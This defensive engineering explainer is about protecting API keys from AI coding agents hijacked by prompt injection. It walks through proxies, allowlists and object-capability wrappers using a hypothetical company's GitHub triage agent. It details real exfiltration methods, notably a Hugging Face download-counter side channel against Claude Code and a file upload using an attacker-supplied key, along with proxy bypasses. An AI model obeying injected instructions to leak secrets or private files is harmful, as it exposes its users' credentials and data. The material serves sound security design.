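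Checking commands is especially difficult with coding agents because their work includes running code. If a malicious issue causes acme's triage agent to write a new test that reads the engineer's token, the command that starts the test is the same as for any other test, so inspecting it won't reveal the difference.

Command checks are most useful for agents with a few simple operations, such as one that only reads an issue and picks a label from a fixed list. They also catch accidents and known attacks. If an agent has a shell or a test runner, command checks slow an attacker down but can't reliably protect a key the agent can read.

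### Network allowlists and very small leaks

An allowlist is meant to stop any hostile code running in the sandbox from sending data to the attacker. Copilot's firewall took this approach in Comment and Control, but failed because the agent could publish through github.com. Meged's third attack on Claude Code showed that the attacker does not need a site where the agent can post text.

By then Anthropic had removed the shell and closed the reporting option, but Meged could still have the agent read secrets. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages asked for permission before contacting any host except about 98, which were exempt so that agents could read documentation without interruption. One of these was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and see how many times others have downloaded it.

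Meged set up 64 repositories on Hugging Face, one for each character that might occur in the key. The agent fetched the repository that stood for the key's first character, which raised that repository's public download counter. Meged saw which counter had changed and so knew the character. The agent repeated this for each position until Meged had the whole key. The agent had made only read requests to an approved website, and none of them contained the key.

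MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-54316, explains that Anthropic had approved the whole hostname, including any repository an attacker might create there. Users' restrictions on Claude Code's tools did not apply to these requests either. The flaw, rated medium severity (6.0), affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163.

Such a narrow channel is enough because keys are short. Each fetch, chosen from 64 possibilities, conveys 6 bits (2^6 = 64), which is enough for one character of a key that uses 64 symbols. A 100-character key therefore takes 100 fetches, or less than two minutes at one fetch per second. The key is at most 75 bytes, so a monitor that looks for large transfers would not detect the theft.

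Slowing the channel helps only if the key also expires quickly. At one bit per minute, all 600 bits would leak in ten hours, and many keys are valid for months. If the key expired after an hour, the attacker would have only 60 bits and no realistic way to guess the other 540. Jones and Hardt's advice to issue tokens that last an hour or less therefore helps against slow leaks, but not against an agent that can post the whole token in a comment.

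Stealing source code this way takes far more fetches than stealing a key. Ten megabytes of code is 80 million bits, which would take more than 13 million fetches at 6 bits each. A strict allowlist can therefore make bulk theft from inside the sandbox impractical, but a key can still leak. A thief who has the key can then download the same ten megabytes directly from the service, using a computer that the allowlist doesn't cover.

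Anthropic can remove Hugging Face from the list or narrow what the agent may fetch there, but it can't do this for every site an agent needs. Any public detail that the agent's requests can change, such as a counter, a label or the time of a post, will serve as a signal. Vendors would have to know about every such detail on each approved host, including any that the host adds later.

Some approved hosts also accept large uploads from anybody with an account. In October 2025, Rehberger showed that data could leak this way from the sandbox where Claude runs code for users of Anthropic's chat product. The sandbox's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which lets customers store files. Injected text got Claude to save the user's data to a file and upload it with an API key the attacker supplied. The allowlist permitted the upload, and the file ended up in the attacker's account.

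An allowlist of hostnames cannot prevent this, because a hostname does not identify the account that receives the data. Removing the victim's key from the sandbox wouldn't help by itself either, since the attacker supplies another key. A proxy that replaces the credential on every request to that host would help, because uploads could then reach only the victim's own account.

Allowlists still stop the simplest thefts. For example, Nakibly and Babo found hidden text that told an agent to call an external server, and an allowlist would block that call. Allowlists are stronger when they are short, specify paths as well as hosts, and leave out sites where strangers can publish. If Acme allowed its triage agent to contact only GitHub, the agent could not send the engineer's token to an unknown server. But the agent posts its findings on a public GitHub page, where a single comment can hold far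 more than 600 bits.

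## How can a proxy add the key after the request leaves the sandbox?

An agent can't post a key in a comment if it doesn't have the key, so developers can move the key to a broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox that holds the real credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. A credential-injecting proxy is a broker that intercepts the sandbox's web requests and adds the credential before forwarding them. Ordinary tools such as git still work because they send the same web requests as before. OpenAI advises developers to use a broker for third-party services where they can, and Cloudflare, Docker, Vercel and NVIDIA have each built one into a product for running agents.

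### One request, step by step

ZenML's tutorial *Credential proxy* shows the idea with three containers on one computer. One runs the agent's commands, another runs the proxy, and the third imitates a private wiki that requires a token.

1. Before the agent starts, a program on the host computer reads the wiki's token from a secret store. It gives the proxy a table of hosts and the header to add for each. The agent's container doesn't receive the token or even its name.
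2. The agent runs a command to fetch a wiki page. The request contains no wiki token, and a setting in the container directs it to the proxy.
3. The proxy looks up the destination in its table. Commercial proxies usually also check a policy here, to decide whether the request may go out at all.
4. The proxy writes the token into the request's Authorization header and forwards it.
5. The wiki accepts the token and returns the page, which the proxy passes back to the agent.

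In this demonstration, the agent's container can also contact the wiki directly, but the wiki rejects those requests because only the proxy adds the token.

Some programs won't start without a key, so developers often put a dummy value in the sandbox. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the manual for a tool that manages secrets, gives the example of a dummy formatted like a Stripe payment key, because Stripe's library checks the format before it sends anything. If the agent publishes the dummy, an attacker gets only a string that no service accepts.

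The proxy can overwrite a fixed header with the real key, or it can find a dummy key in the request and replace it with the real one. Swapping works with more services. Kenney and colleagues tried an overwriting proxy with FRED, an economic data service, and the call failed because FRED requires the key in the web address and the proxy had put it in a header. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, can swap dummy keys in headers and web addresses, and in request bodies if the developer turns that on, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*. Amazon's cloud services require the client to sign each request with its key instead of sending the key, so OpenShell's proxy signs those requests itself.

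If a proxy replaces dummy keys in request bodies and the agent posts the dummy as the text of a GitHub comment, the proxy will publish the real key. Docker avoids this by replacing dummies only in certain request headers, and users can change which ones.

### Reading encrypted traffic

ZenML's imitation wiki uses plain HTTP, which a proxy can read and change. Almost all real services use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between client and server with a protocol called TLS. The proxy can't add a header to a request encrypted for the service, so it has to get the client to encrypt the request for the proxy instead.

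TLS is designed to prevent exactly this. A server has to present a certificate for its hostname, and the client accepts it only if a certificate authority (CA) that the client trusts has signed it. The sandbox's operator therefore creates a new CA and adds it to the list of authorities that programs in the sandbox trust. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes what happens when the agent then contacts GitHub:

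- The client asks for a connection to api.github.com. It names the host in its first message, which is unencrypted.
- The proxy presents a certificate for api.github.com signed by the sandbox's CA. The client accepts it and sends its request.
- The proxy decrypts the request and adds the key.
- The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, to the real GitHub, and forwards the request.

The proxy has to check GitHub's certificate itself, because the client only ever sees the substitute.

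The CA's private key must stay outside the sandbox, since anyone who has it can impersonate any website to programs that trust the CA. Cloudflare creates a separate CA and key for each sandbox, so a stolen key would endanger only one sandbox.

Every program in the sandbox also has to trust the CA. Most use the operating system's list of trusted CAs, but some have their own list and need an extra setting. A program that accepts only one particular certificate won't connect. The proxy must also support the protocol the program uses. Varlock's proxy handles only HTTP/1.1, so WebSockets and services that require HTTP/2 don't work on any host where it adds a key.

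Developers can give the agent the proxy's own address, so that the proxy doesn't have to impersonate the service. This works only for programs that let the user change the service's address. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare agents in which the agent sends its model requests to a port on its own machine, where a companion container adds the Anthropic key and forwards them. The designers had found credentials in start-up scripts and configuration files that every user could read.

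### Cloudflare's outbound Workers

Cloudflare runs sandboxes for other companies' agents. In April 2026 it added outbound Workers, short JavaScript functions that receive the web requests leaving a sandbox. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), they run on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. They therefore add little delay and can hold secrets that the sandbox can't read.

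A developer assigns a function to a hostname. The function for github.com copies the request, adds a token from its own environment and sends the copy on. It could also log, change or refuse the request. This lets developers impose limits that the service doesn't offer, such as allowing only GET requests, which normally just read data. They can replace the token at any time, and the next request will use the new one.

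The function also receives the ID of the sandbox that made the request and can use it to look up a key, so two sandboxes can run the same code and contact the same server with different keys. The agent doesn't need a password to show which sandbox it is in, because Cloudflare's platform identifies the sandbox by where the connection came from.

Other brokers require the agent to hold a credential for the broker itself. In ZenML's example, the agent's container holds a password for the proxy. A hijacked agent could read this password, but could use it only to send requests through the proxy. WorkOS's *Relay*, a hosted broker, requires a much more powerful credential. The agent sends its requests to Relay, authenticates with the company's WorkOS API key and names the user it is acting for in a header. That key authorises every WorkOS call in the company's environment. WorkOS's *How to let AI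 agents act on behalf of users* (2026) acknowledges that moving one secret while leaving a more powerful one behind is "a lateral move, not an improvement".

Rules in Cloudflare's system can also change while the sandbox is running. In one example, a trusted program outside the sandbox first allows connections to GitHub and npm, has the sandbox download the project and its packages, and then blocks all web traffic before the agent starts work. The new rule applies to the next request on any connection that is already open. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the final rule must still allow requests to the model's host, but the agent can no longer reach the sites it needed only for set-up.

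According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, containers have open internet access unless the developer turns it off, and the functions don't receive HTTPS requests until the developer turns on interception. Cloudflare checks its lists of denied and allowed hosts first, then any function for the specific host, then any general function. If no function applies, a request to an allowed host goes out unchanged.

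### Docker, Vercel and OpenShell

The other three products differ mainly in how much of a request the developer can control.

| | What the sandbox holds | What the proxy does | What can be filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outbound Workers | No key | Runs the developer's function | Any part of a web request |
| Docker Sandboxes | A dummy such as "proxy-managed" | Overwrites the authentication header | Destination |
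| Vercel Sandbox | No key | Adds or replaces chosen headers | Destination, path, method, query, headers |
| OpenShell, model traffic | Any dummy | Removes the sandbox's credentials and adds its own | Everything except listed model operations |

Docker Sandboxes can run on a developer's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the keys normally stay in the operating system's password store, and a proxy on the host adds them to outgoing requests. Outside developers can package an agent as a "kit", and Docker asks the user to approve each credential the kit would use and the domains that may receive it. In CI, nobody can respond to that prompt, so the sandbox starts without any credential that wasn't approved beforehand.

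Vercel's proxy decrypts traffic only for domains where it has to change, redirect or answer requests. For other allowed domains, it reads the hostname at the start of the connection and passes the encrypted traffic through. Developers can limit a key to certain paths or methods, but Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that a request that matches no rule still reaches the service, without the key. To block it, the developer has to add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't handle.

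OpenShell has a special address for calls to AI models, where its proxy replaces whatever key and model name the sandbox supplied with the configured ones. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* lists the few operations the proxy accepts, such as requesting a completion or listing the available models, and the proxy denies the rest. NVIDIA can be this strict because a coding agent needs very few operations from a model provider. The agent needs far more from services like GitHub, and for those OpenShell replaces dummy keys with real ones under a separate network policy.

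### When is the key safe?

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. Code in the sandbox could make an authenticated call to GitHub, but they found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request before it left the sandbox. All 16 of their security checks passed, but the test was small and covered only some of the ways a key can leak. For a hijacked agent to be unable to leak the key, the following conditions must hold.

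**The proxy adds the key only if the request's host exactly matches an approved one.** Otherwise, the agent can contact an attacker's server and the proxy will send the key there. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a related flaw in the agent OpenClaw, which could send its gateway's credentials to an address supplied by the model. The flaw involved only addresses on the same machine, which limited who could receive the credentials.

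Loose host patterns can cause the same problem. In Cloudflare's host lists, an asterisk matches any sequence of characters, so *github.com would also match notgithub.com. Vercel avoids this by letting an asterisk stand only for whole parts of a name between dots. OpenShell ties each key to a host, port and path, and rejects a request that sends the dummy key anywhere else, even to a host the network policy allows. The Corvic broker also withheld keys from the wrong hosts when tested. Three services that repeat back whatever they receive got no key, and OpenAI's API reported missing authentication while the GitHub key was in use.

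The proxy also has to ensure that the request really goes to the approved host. Docker, Varlock and WorkOS don't add keys to plain HTTP requests, which have no certificate to prove which server is answering. Even with HTTPS, a client can name an approved host when it connects and a different one inside the encrypted request, and some servers that host many sites use the inner name to choose the site. Vercel documents a rule that overwrites the inner name with the approved one.

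**The proxy doesn't carry the key through a redirect.** A server can answer a request by redirecting the client to another address. If the proxy follows the redirect and sends the same headers, the key reaches a host that no rule allowed. To exploit this, an attacker would need an approved service that redirects to an address of their choice. WorkOS's broker returns the redirect to the agent without following it. If the agent follows it, the proxy treats that as a new request and checks the destination.

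GitLab's *GHSA-6mgf-v5j7-45cr* (2026) reports the same type of flaw in OpenClaw. When a redirect led to another site, OpenClaw removed the standard Authorization header but kept others that often contain keys, such as X-Api-Key. The fix forwards only a short list of harmless headers. Browser makers agreed on a similar protection, but the change to Chrome's engine announced in Ishibashi's *Intent to Ship* (2023) covers only the Authorization header.

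On Cloudflare, whether a function follows redirects depends on how the developer writes it. Requests arriving at a Worker are set not to follow redirects, but new requests follow them by default. A function that copies the incoming request, as in Cloudflare's examples, should keep the safer setting. One that builds a new request has to turn off redirect following explicitly. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects.

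**The service doesn't send the key back.** Debugging pages and some error messages repeat the headers they received. If a service that receives the real key does this, its response carries the key into the sandbox. Varlock advises developers to assume that any agent with access to such a service can recover the secret. The Corvic test doesn't cover this case, because none of the three services that repeated their input was supposed to receive a key.

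**The proxy removes keys from responses.** This is an unreliable backup in case a service does return one. Varlock looks for exact copies of the key in small, uncompressed text responses, so a hijacked agent can avoid the check by requesting a compressed response. Docker also recognises several encoded forms of the key and rejects responses with encodings it doesn't support. But it checks a response only if it inserted a user-defined "custom" secret into the request, and it can miss a key that the service has split up. OpenShell doesn't alter response content.

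Responses can also contain new credentials. When an agent signs in to a service through OAuth, a standard way to grant access without sharing a password, the service returns a token. Docker replaces the token with a dummy by default, but a kit's author can turn this off.

**The proxy replaces credentials supplied by the sandbox.** This protects the user's data more than the key, because otherwise an agent can upload the user's files with an attacker's key, as in Rehberger's attack on Claude's sandbox. Vercel's proxy overwrites any header from the sandbox that has the same name as the one it adds. A proxy that only replaces dummy keys would not stop the attack, because a request with the attacker's key contains no dummy. Overwriting one header may not be enough either if the service also accepts keys in others. OpenShell's model address is stricter and removes every header not on its allowed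 list.

**The agent can reach the network only through the proxy and has no copy of the key.** Many proxies rely on environment variables to direct programs' traffic, but a program can ignore them. Blaxel's *Proxy domains* describes a firewall setting that forces all traffic through the proxy. With internet access turned off, Cloudflare blocks everything except web traffic the developer has allowed and queries to Cloudflare's own DNS servers. Vercel warns that allowing a range of IP addresses lets code bypass its domain rules.

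If the key exists only in the proxy, an agent that bypasses the proxy doesn't get the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore ranks a broker above a locked network as protection against tools that bypass a gateway. But an agent on an open network can still send out private data, including any copy of the key it finds elsewhere. Varlock's proxy runs under the same user account as the agent, so without a separate sandbox a determined agent could fetch the secret from its original source. Kenney and colleagues also checked the internal addresses where cloud machines can request credentials and got no response.

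By default, Docker also lets programs in the sandbox request signatures from the user's SSH agent, a program on the host that holds login keys. Sandboxed programs can't copy the private keys, but they can use them to log in to any server that accepts the keys and that the network policy allows.

### The proxy at acme

Suppose acme moves its triage agent into a Cloudflare sandbox and gives the engineer's token to an outbound Worker, which adds it to every request to GitHub. The stranger files the same issue as before. If the issue tells the agent to reveal the token, the agent can post at most a dummy token. The stranger can't use the real token to browse acme's repositories from a laptop, but the Worker that holds it becomes a target.

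If the issue tells the agent to fetch a file from acme/billing, the attack still works. The agent sends GitHub a request without a token. The Worker matches the host and adds the token, and GitHub returns the file because the engineer has access to it. The agent then quotes the file in its public comment. All the conditions for keeping the key safe have held, and the Worker has behaved as intended, since the GitHub example in Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* is meant to authenticate any request the agent makes to GitHub.

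ZenML gives the same warning about its own proxy, which adds the token to any request for an allowed host, whatever the path or method. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats out of 25, before and after adding a broker. The risk of an agent finding a credential in its environment fell from 20 to 4, but the risk from a credential with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are their own judgements, but acme's case shows why the permissions risk fell less.

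Acme does gain some control, because every authenticated call passes through the Worker, where acme can log it or cut it off. Acme could also have the Worker refuse any path outside acme/app, but the check would have to cover every route to the same files. These include git downloads, GitHub's REST API and its GraphQL API, where the repository's name is in the request body rather than the path. Acme can set such a limit more directly with an object that has a few fixed methods.

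Acme could also switch tokens after the set-up phase. The tests need only one file from another private repository, so a program outside the sandbox could let the sandbox download that file with the engineer's token. The program could then switch the Worker to a token that works only on acme/app before the agent reads the issue. A request for acme/billing would still leave the sandbox and get a token, but GitHub would refuse it.

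## How can a program call a service through an object instead of a key?

Acme's proxy kept the engineer's token out of the sandbox, but the agent could still fetch a file from acme/billing because its code set the web address and the proxy added the token. Acme can stop the code from setting the address by giving it an object with a few methods, such as one that reads an issue. Each method sends its arguments to a broker, which holds the token and writes the GitHub request. The code can call these methods but cannot make any other request to GitHub.

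A program can call a service through an object capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The idea comes from early work on operating systems, whose designers faced a similar problem.

### The compiler and the billing file

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Henry Levy's history of capability systems. In their design for an operating system that would run many people's programs at once, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list, so it can't refer to an object that isn't listed.

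Many operating systems instead let a program refer to any file by name and then check whether the program has permission. Norm Hardy's 1988 *The Confused Deputy* describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept its compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, in a directory with the name SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output.
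2. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to the file STAT in the same directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
4. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The compiler had a licence for that directory, so the system agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

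Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had some authority from the user and some from its licence, and it could not specify which to use for a particular file.

Checking the file name would have been a poor fix. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It couldn't refuse only BILL either, because there were other sensitive files and Tymshare might add more. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

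With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL couldn't pass the compiler a capability for it. The compiler would never handle file names, so nobody would have to check them.

Acme's proxy is in the same position as the compiler. The engineer's token gives it authority over acme/billing, and it uses that authority on a request that took the name from the stranger's issue.

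### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone who is allowed through. In Unix, for example, a program presents no credential when it asks to open a file, and the request either succeeds or fails.

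A credential-injecting proxy makes an API key's authority ambient in this sense, because code in the sandbox can reach a repository just by naming it. Without the proxy, the authority is not ambient, because the program has to choose the key and attach it.

Requiring keys doesn't prevent confusion either. Miller and colleagues point out that someone who tries every key on the ring can still open the wrong door for someone else. A proxy that looks up tokens by hostname has much the same problem, because it finds a token for whatever host the request names.

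Miller and colleagues therefore recommend combining a resource's name with the permission to use it. If a program can refer to a resource only through a reference that also grants access (a capability), an attacker without access has no reference to pass to the program. This prevents the type of confusion in Hardy's story, but a buggy program that holds several capabilities can still use the wrong one.

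### Strings and references

A bearer key is a string, so a program can copy it anywhere it can write text. An object capability is a reference that the system keeps separate from ordinary data.

That separation was at issue in a dispute over whether capability systems can stop secrets from leaking. In 1984, W. E. Boebert described an attack with two programs, which Miller and colleagues call Alice and Bob. Bob can read secret memory but must not write to public memory, because he could leak the secrets there. Alice can write to public memory and stores her capability for doing so there. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to copy the secrets out. Boebert concluded that capability systems could not enforce the rule. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data, and that nearly all capability systems prevent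 this.

API keys do have the weakness that Boebert described, because a key is data. But if the agent holds a reference instead of a key, it can put at most a description of that reference in a comment, and the description gives readers no access.

The agent could pass on a real reference only through a connection that carries references. In an object-capability system, Alice can give Bob access to a third object, Carol, only if she already has references to both Bob and Carol. An operator can therefore follow the existing references to work out who might ever obtain an object. The stranger who files an issue at acme has no connection to the agent's code that carries references. The stranger may still get the agent to use the object for them, but only while the agent is running.

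References also make it easy to grant only part of one's access. To attenuate a capability, a programmer writes a new object that holds the stronger one privately and offers fewer or narrower methods. Cloudflare's *Bindings* gives an example in which many customers share one storage system. A wrapper object offers only methods to read and write a value, and it adds the customer's prefix to every name, so code that asks for "settings" gets that customer's settings.

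Revocation also works through an extra object. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to Carol. She gives Bob a forwarding object that passes his calls to Carol, and she keeps a switch for it. When she turns the switch off, the forwarding object drops its reference to Carol. Bob still has the object, but neither he nor anyone he gave it to can reach Carol through it. But revoking a token cuts off every program that uses it, including programs that haven't misused it.

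### Bindings

Cloudflare applies this idea in Workers, its platform for running small programs on its servers. On most platforms, a program's environment variables are strings, some of which are keys. In Workers, the environment can also contain live objects, which Cloudflare calls bindings. A program that needs a stored value calls a method on its storage binding, without first connecting to the storage or presenting a key. Cloudflare explained in 2024 that a storage binding contains a secret key that the program cannot read.

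Bindings also prevent server-side request forgery, a common form of the confused deputy problem on the web. Suppose a website's server downloads profile pictures from addresses that users give it. An attacker can give it the address of an internal service that only the server can reach, and the site then shows the service's reply as the attacker's picture. If the server can reach the internal service only through a binding, the service has no address for the attacker to give. In 2024 there was one exception, because a Worker running in front of a customer's own web server could still reach that server through an ordinary web request.

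At the time, Cloudflare did not consider bindings full object capabilities, because a Worker couldn't pass a binding to another Worker. That changed when Cloudflare built a system for code written by AI models. In this system, a Worker starts a sandbox and passes in whatever objects the code should have.

### Code Mode and Dynamic Workers

Cloudflare introduced Code Mode in September 2025, mainly to make agents more efficient. Varda and Pai argue in *Code Mode* that language models are better at writing programs than at making tool calls, because they have learned from far more real code than real tool calls. Code Mode therefore converts the tools of an MCP server into a TypeScript interface. (TypeScript is JavaScript with declared types for the values each function takes and returns.) The model gets a single tool, which runs programs the model writes against this interface. A program can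 pass the result of one call to the next without sending everything back through the model. A later Cloudflare post, Varda, Pai and Gupta's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, reports that converting an MCP server this way can cut token usage by 81 per cent.

The program runs in an isolate, a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, so Cloudflare can create a new one for each piece of code and then discard it. In Code Mode, the isolate has no network access, and JavaScript's two general functions for making connections produce errors. The code can reach anything outside it only through bindings that represent the agent's MCP servers. Every call on a binding goes first to a supervisor outside the isolate, which holds the access tokens and adds them to the request. Varda and Pai conclude that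 the model "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys".

In 2026, Cloudflare opened the underlying system, Dynamic Workers, to all paying Workers customers as a beta. An ordinary Worker, the loader, supplies the generated code, a list of bindings and a network setting. Cloudflare's *Egress control* explains that this setting can block all outbound connections, so the code can reach outside services only through its bindings. The setting can also send every connection through a function the developer writes, which could add credentials much as outbound Workers do. With the network blocked, the code starts with almost no ambient authority, and the developer grants access one resource at a time (Pai and Reznykova, in *Project Think*).

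### How a method call leaves the sandbox

Generated code calls a binding as it would call a local library, but the method runs in the loader. The two communicate by remote procedure call (RPC), which lets a program call a function in another program. Cloudflare's RPC system is Cap'n Web. The first part of its name is short for "capabilities and", and Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) describes how it passes references:

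1. The loader passes an object to the sandbox. Cap'n Web keeps the object where it is, enters it in a table of objects the loader has shared, and sends the sandbox only the number of the entry.
2. The sandbox receives a stub, a stand-in for the object that is tied to this number.
3. The generated code calls a method on the stub. Cap'n Web sends the loader the number, the method's name and the arguments.
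4. The loader finds the object in its table and runs the method, which can use a secret token to call an outside service.
5. The loader sends back the method's result.

The number works only on this connection, so a stranger who reads it in a public comment can't use it. If the generated code guesses other numbers, it can reach only objects that the loader has already shared with it. Cloudflare says that stubs have no global identifier, and that a program can get a stub only by receiving it.

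Workers has had its own built-in version of this RPC system for longer. Varda (2025) says in a mailing list message, *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, that the built-in version behaves the same way.

### The triage object at acme

Acme can now give its triage agent an object that reads issues in acme/app and posts one comment. The model receives this description:

```ts
interface Triage {
  readIssue(id: number): Promise<{ title: string; body: string }>;
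  postComment(text: string): Promise<void>;
}
```

Neither method takes a repository or a token. Acme supplies both in the loader, which runs outside the sandbox:

```ts
type Props = { token: string; repo: string; issue: number; job: string };

export class TriageAccess extends WorkerEntrypoint<Cloudflare.Env, Props> {
  async readIssue(id: number) {
    if (!Number.isSafeInteger(id) || id < 1) throw new Error("Bad issue number");
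    const { token, repo } = this.ctx.props;
    const found = await github(token, "GET", `/repos/${repo}/issues/${id}`);
    return { title: found.title, body: found.body };
  }

  async postComment(text: string) {
    if (typeof text !== "string") throw new Error("Text only");
    const { token, repo, issue, job } = this.ctx.props;
    if (!(await claimComment(job))) throw new Error("Comment already used");
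    await github(token, "POST", `/repos/${repo}/issues/${issue}/comments`, { body: text });
  }
}
```

Acme writes two helper functions for this class. The first, `github`, sends a request with the token. The second, `claimComment`, records in acme's storage that the job has used its one comment, or returns false if the job had already used it. It has to check and record in a single step because the generated code could call `postComment` twice at once.

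When someone files issue 412, the loader creates an object for that issue and starts the sandbox:

```ts
const triage = ctx.exports.TriageAccess({
  props: { token: env.GITHUB_TOKEN, repo: "acme/app", issue: 412, job: jobId },
});

const sandbox = env.LOADER.load({
  env: { TRIAGE: triage },
  globalOutbound: null,          // no network
  mainModule: "triage.js",
  modules: { "triage.js": codeFromModel },
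  compatibilityDate: "2026-09-01",
});
```

The values in `props` stay in the loader. The generated code can read the issue with `env.TRIAGE.readIssue(412)` and reply with `env.TRIAGE.postComment(...)`.

Now suppose that the stranger's issue takes over the model, so that the stranger in effect writes all the code in the sandbox. To print the token, the code would first have to find it. The sandbox's environment contains only the stub, and printing the stub doesn't reveal what the loader holds. Of the class's two methods, one returns an issue's title and body, and the other returns nothing. The code can call a made-up method such as `getToken()`, since a stub accepts any method name, but the call fails in the loader because the class has no such method. The code also can't fetch the token from another machine, because it has no network access.

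The stranger could get the token by breaking out of the isolate or through a mistake acme made in the loader. For example, `github` might put the whole failed request, including the token, into its error message, and the loader might pass that message on. Acme should therefore write its own short error messages.

The code can't fetch a file from acme/billing because it has no way to name that repository to GitHub. The only argument that affects which GitHub page the loader reads is the issue number, which the loader puts after "acme/app". The code can write "acme/billing" in a comment, but there it is only text. Under the proxy, the code could request a file from acme/billing, and somebody had to recognise and refuse that request.

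This depends on the check at the start of `readIssue`. TypeScript's declarations aren't enforced when the program runs, so Cloudflare warns that a malicious client can call a method with arguments of the wrong type. Without the check, the code could send a string instead of a number. Web addresses, like file paths, can contain steps that lead up to a parent folder, so a string could change the path from acme/app to acme/billing. The loader would then be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, using the engineer's authority on a name supplied by a stranger. Acme should also stop `github` from following redirects, because GitHub may redirect a request for an issue that has moved to another repository.

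The object also gives less access than the token behind it, since it covers only one repository's issues and a single comment. Acme can have both methods check whether the job is still open, so that the object stops working when the job ends. Other jobs that use the same token would continue.

### Interfaces and filters

Acme could try to enforce the same limits in the proxy by refusing every request except the two it wants to allow. Kenton Varda has argued in several Cloudflare posts that this is the harder way. He leads the development of Workers and created Cap'n Web (GitNation's *No REST for Cap'n Web* (2026)).

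When a proxy filters requests, the sandbox writes the complete web request and the proxy has to work out what the service will do with it. Varda and colleagues note that HTTP requests are complicated, and that any header or parameter may change their meaning. At acme, a filter would have to recognise the repository's name on every route to its files, and interpret each request exactly as GitHub does. A wrapper doesn't need to interpret requests, because the loader writes them itself and takes only a number or a piece of text from the sandbox.

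Varda and Pai add that the model can't easily predict which requests the proxy's filters will block, so it may make calls that fail. With an interface, the model can call any method listed. An interface can also take much less text to describe. Varda and colleagues describe a chat room in a few lines of TypeScript, and the equivalent description of an HTTP interface takes several times as many.

Mistakes are also easier to notice with an object than with a filter that allows everything acme doesn't block. Someone will probably notice if acme forgets to write a method that the agent needs, because the agent can't finish its job. If acme forgets to block a route in the filter, the agent works normally and nobody notices until an attacker uses the route.

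| | Key in the sandbox | Credential-injecting proxy | Object with fixed methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's code holds | The token | No token, or a dummy | A stub that works only in that sandbox |
| Who names the repository | The agent's code | The agent's code | Acme's loader |
| Who writes the request to GitHub | The agent's code | The agent's code; the proxy adds the token | Acme's loader |
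| What limits the calls | The token's permissions | The token's permissions and any filter | The token's permissions and the methods |
| Do git and existing libraries work? | Yes | Usually | Not without extra work |

This last difference in mistakes comes from whether requests are allowed or refused by default. A filter can also refuse by default, as NVIDIA's does for model calls. If acme's filter allowed only two exact paths, it would be about as short as the wrapper. It would still have to interpret requests an attacker wrote, while the wrapper has to check one number and one string. The wrapper's advantage is therefore real, but smaller than it appears in Varda's comparison.

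An interface makes the most sense when an agent needs a few operations from a large service, as acme's does. An agent that needs most of GitHub would need a wrapper for most of GitHub, and a filter that blocks a few dangerous operations might be less work. Varda and colleagues consider plain HTTP a reasonable choice when the service is popular and covered in the model's training data, or when the agent's code uses a library that expects HTTP. In other cases they prefer an interface.

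### Existing tools

The biggest practical drawback is that most development tools can't use a binding. Git, package managers, and most libraries for web services are designed to contact a server over the network. Dynamic Workers are also best suited to JavaScript. They can run Python and WebAssembly, a format that other languages can compile to, but small programs load and run more slowly in these than in JavaScript.

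Pai and Reznykova deal with this by giving agents a series of environments, each more powerful than the last. The first is a store of files that the agent can search and edit. The second is an isolate without network access, and the third is an isolate that can also load npm packages. The fourth is a headless web browser. The fifth is a full sandbox, where the agent can use git, compilers and test runners. They want agents to be useful in the first environment and to get the others only when necessary.

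Acme's agent needs the last level because it runs the project's tests. Acme could split the job by adding a `runTests` method to the triage object. When the agent calls it, the loader starts a full sandbox, copies in the project and the file that the tests need from another private repository, and returns the test output. That sandbox doesn't need a GitHub token or a network connection, because the loader has already fetched everything. But the test code can read the private file and print its contents in the output.

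If a tool must contact a service while it runs, acme can put it in a container and use outbound Workers, which Cloudflare provides for this purpose. The triage object's restrictions then don't apply to that tool's requests, so acme would want to allow such requests only for the few tasks that need them.

### Wrappers that are too general

Someone also has to write each wrapper and update it when the service changes. This might take an afternoon for one agent with two methods, but a company may have dozens of agents and services. Cloudflare therefore generates many interfaces automatically, though a generated interface is no narrower than its source.

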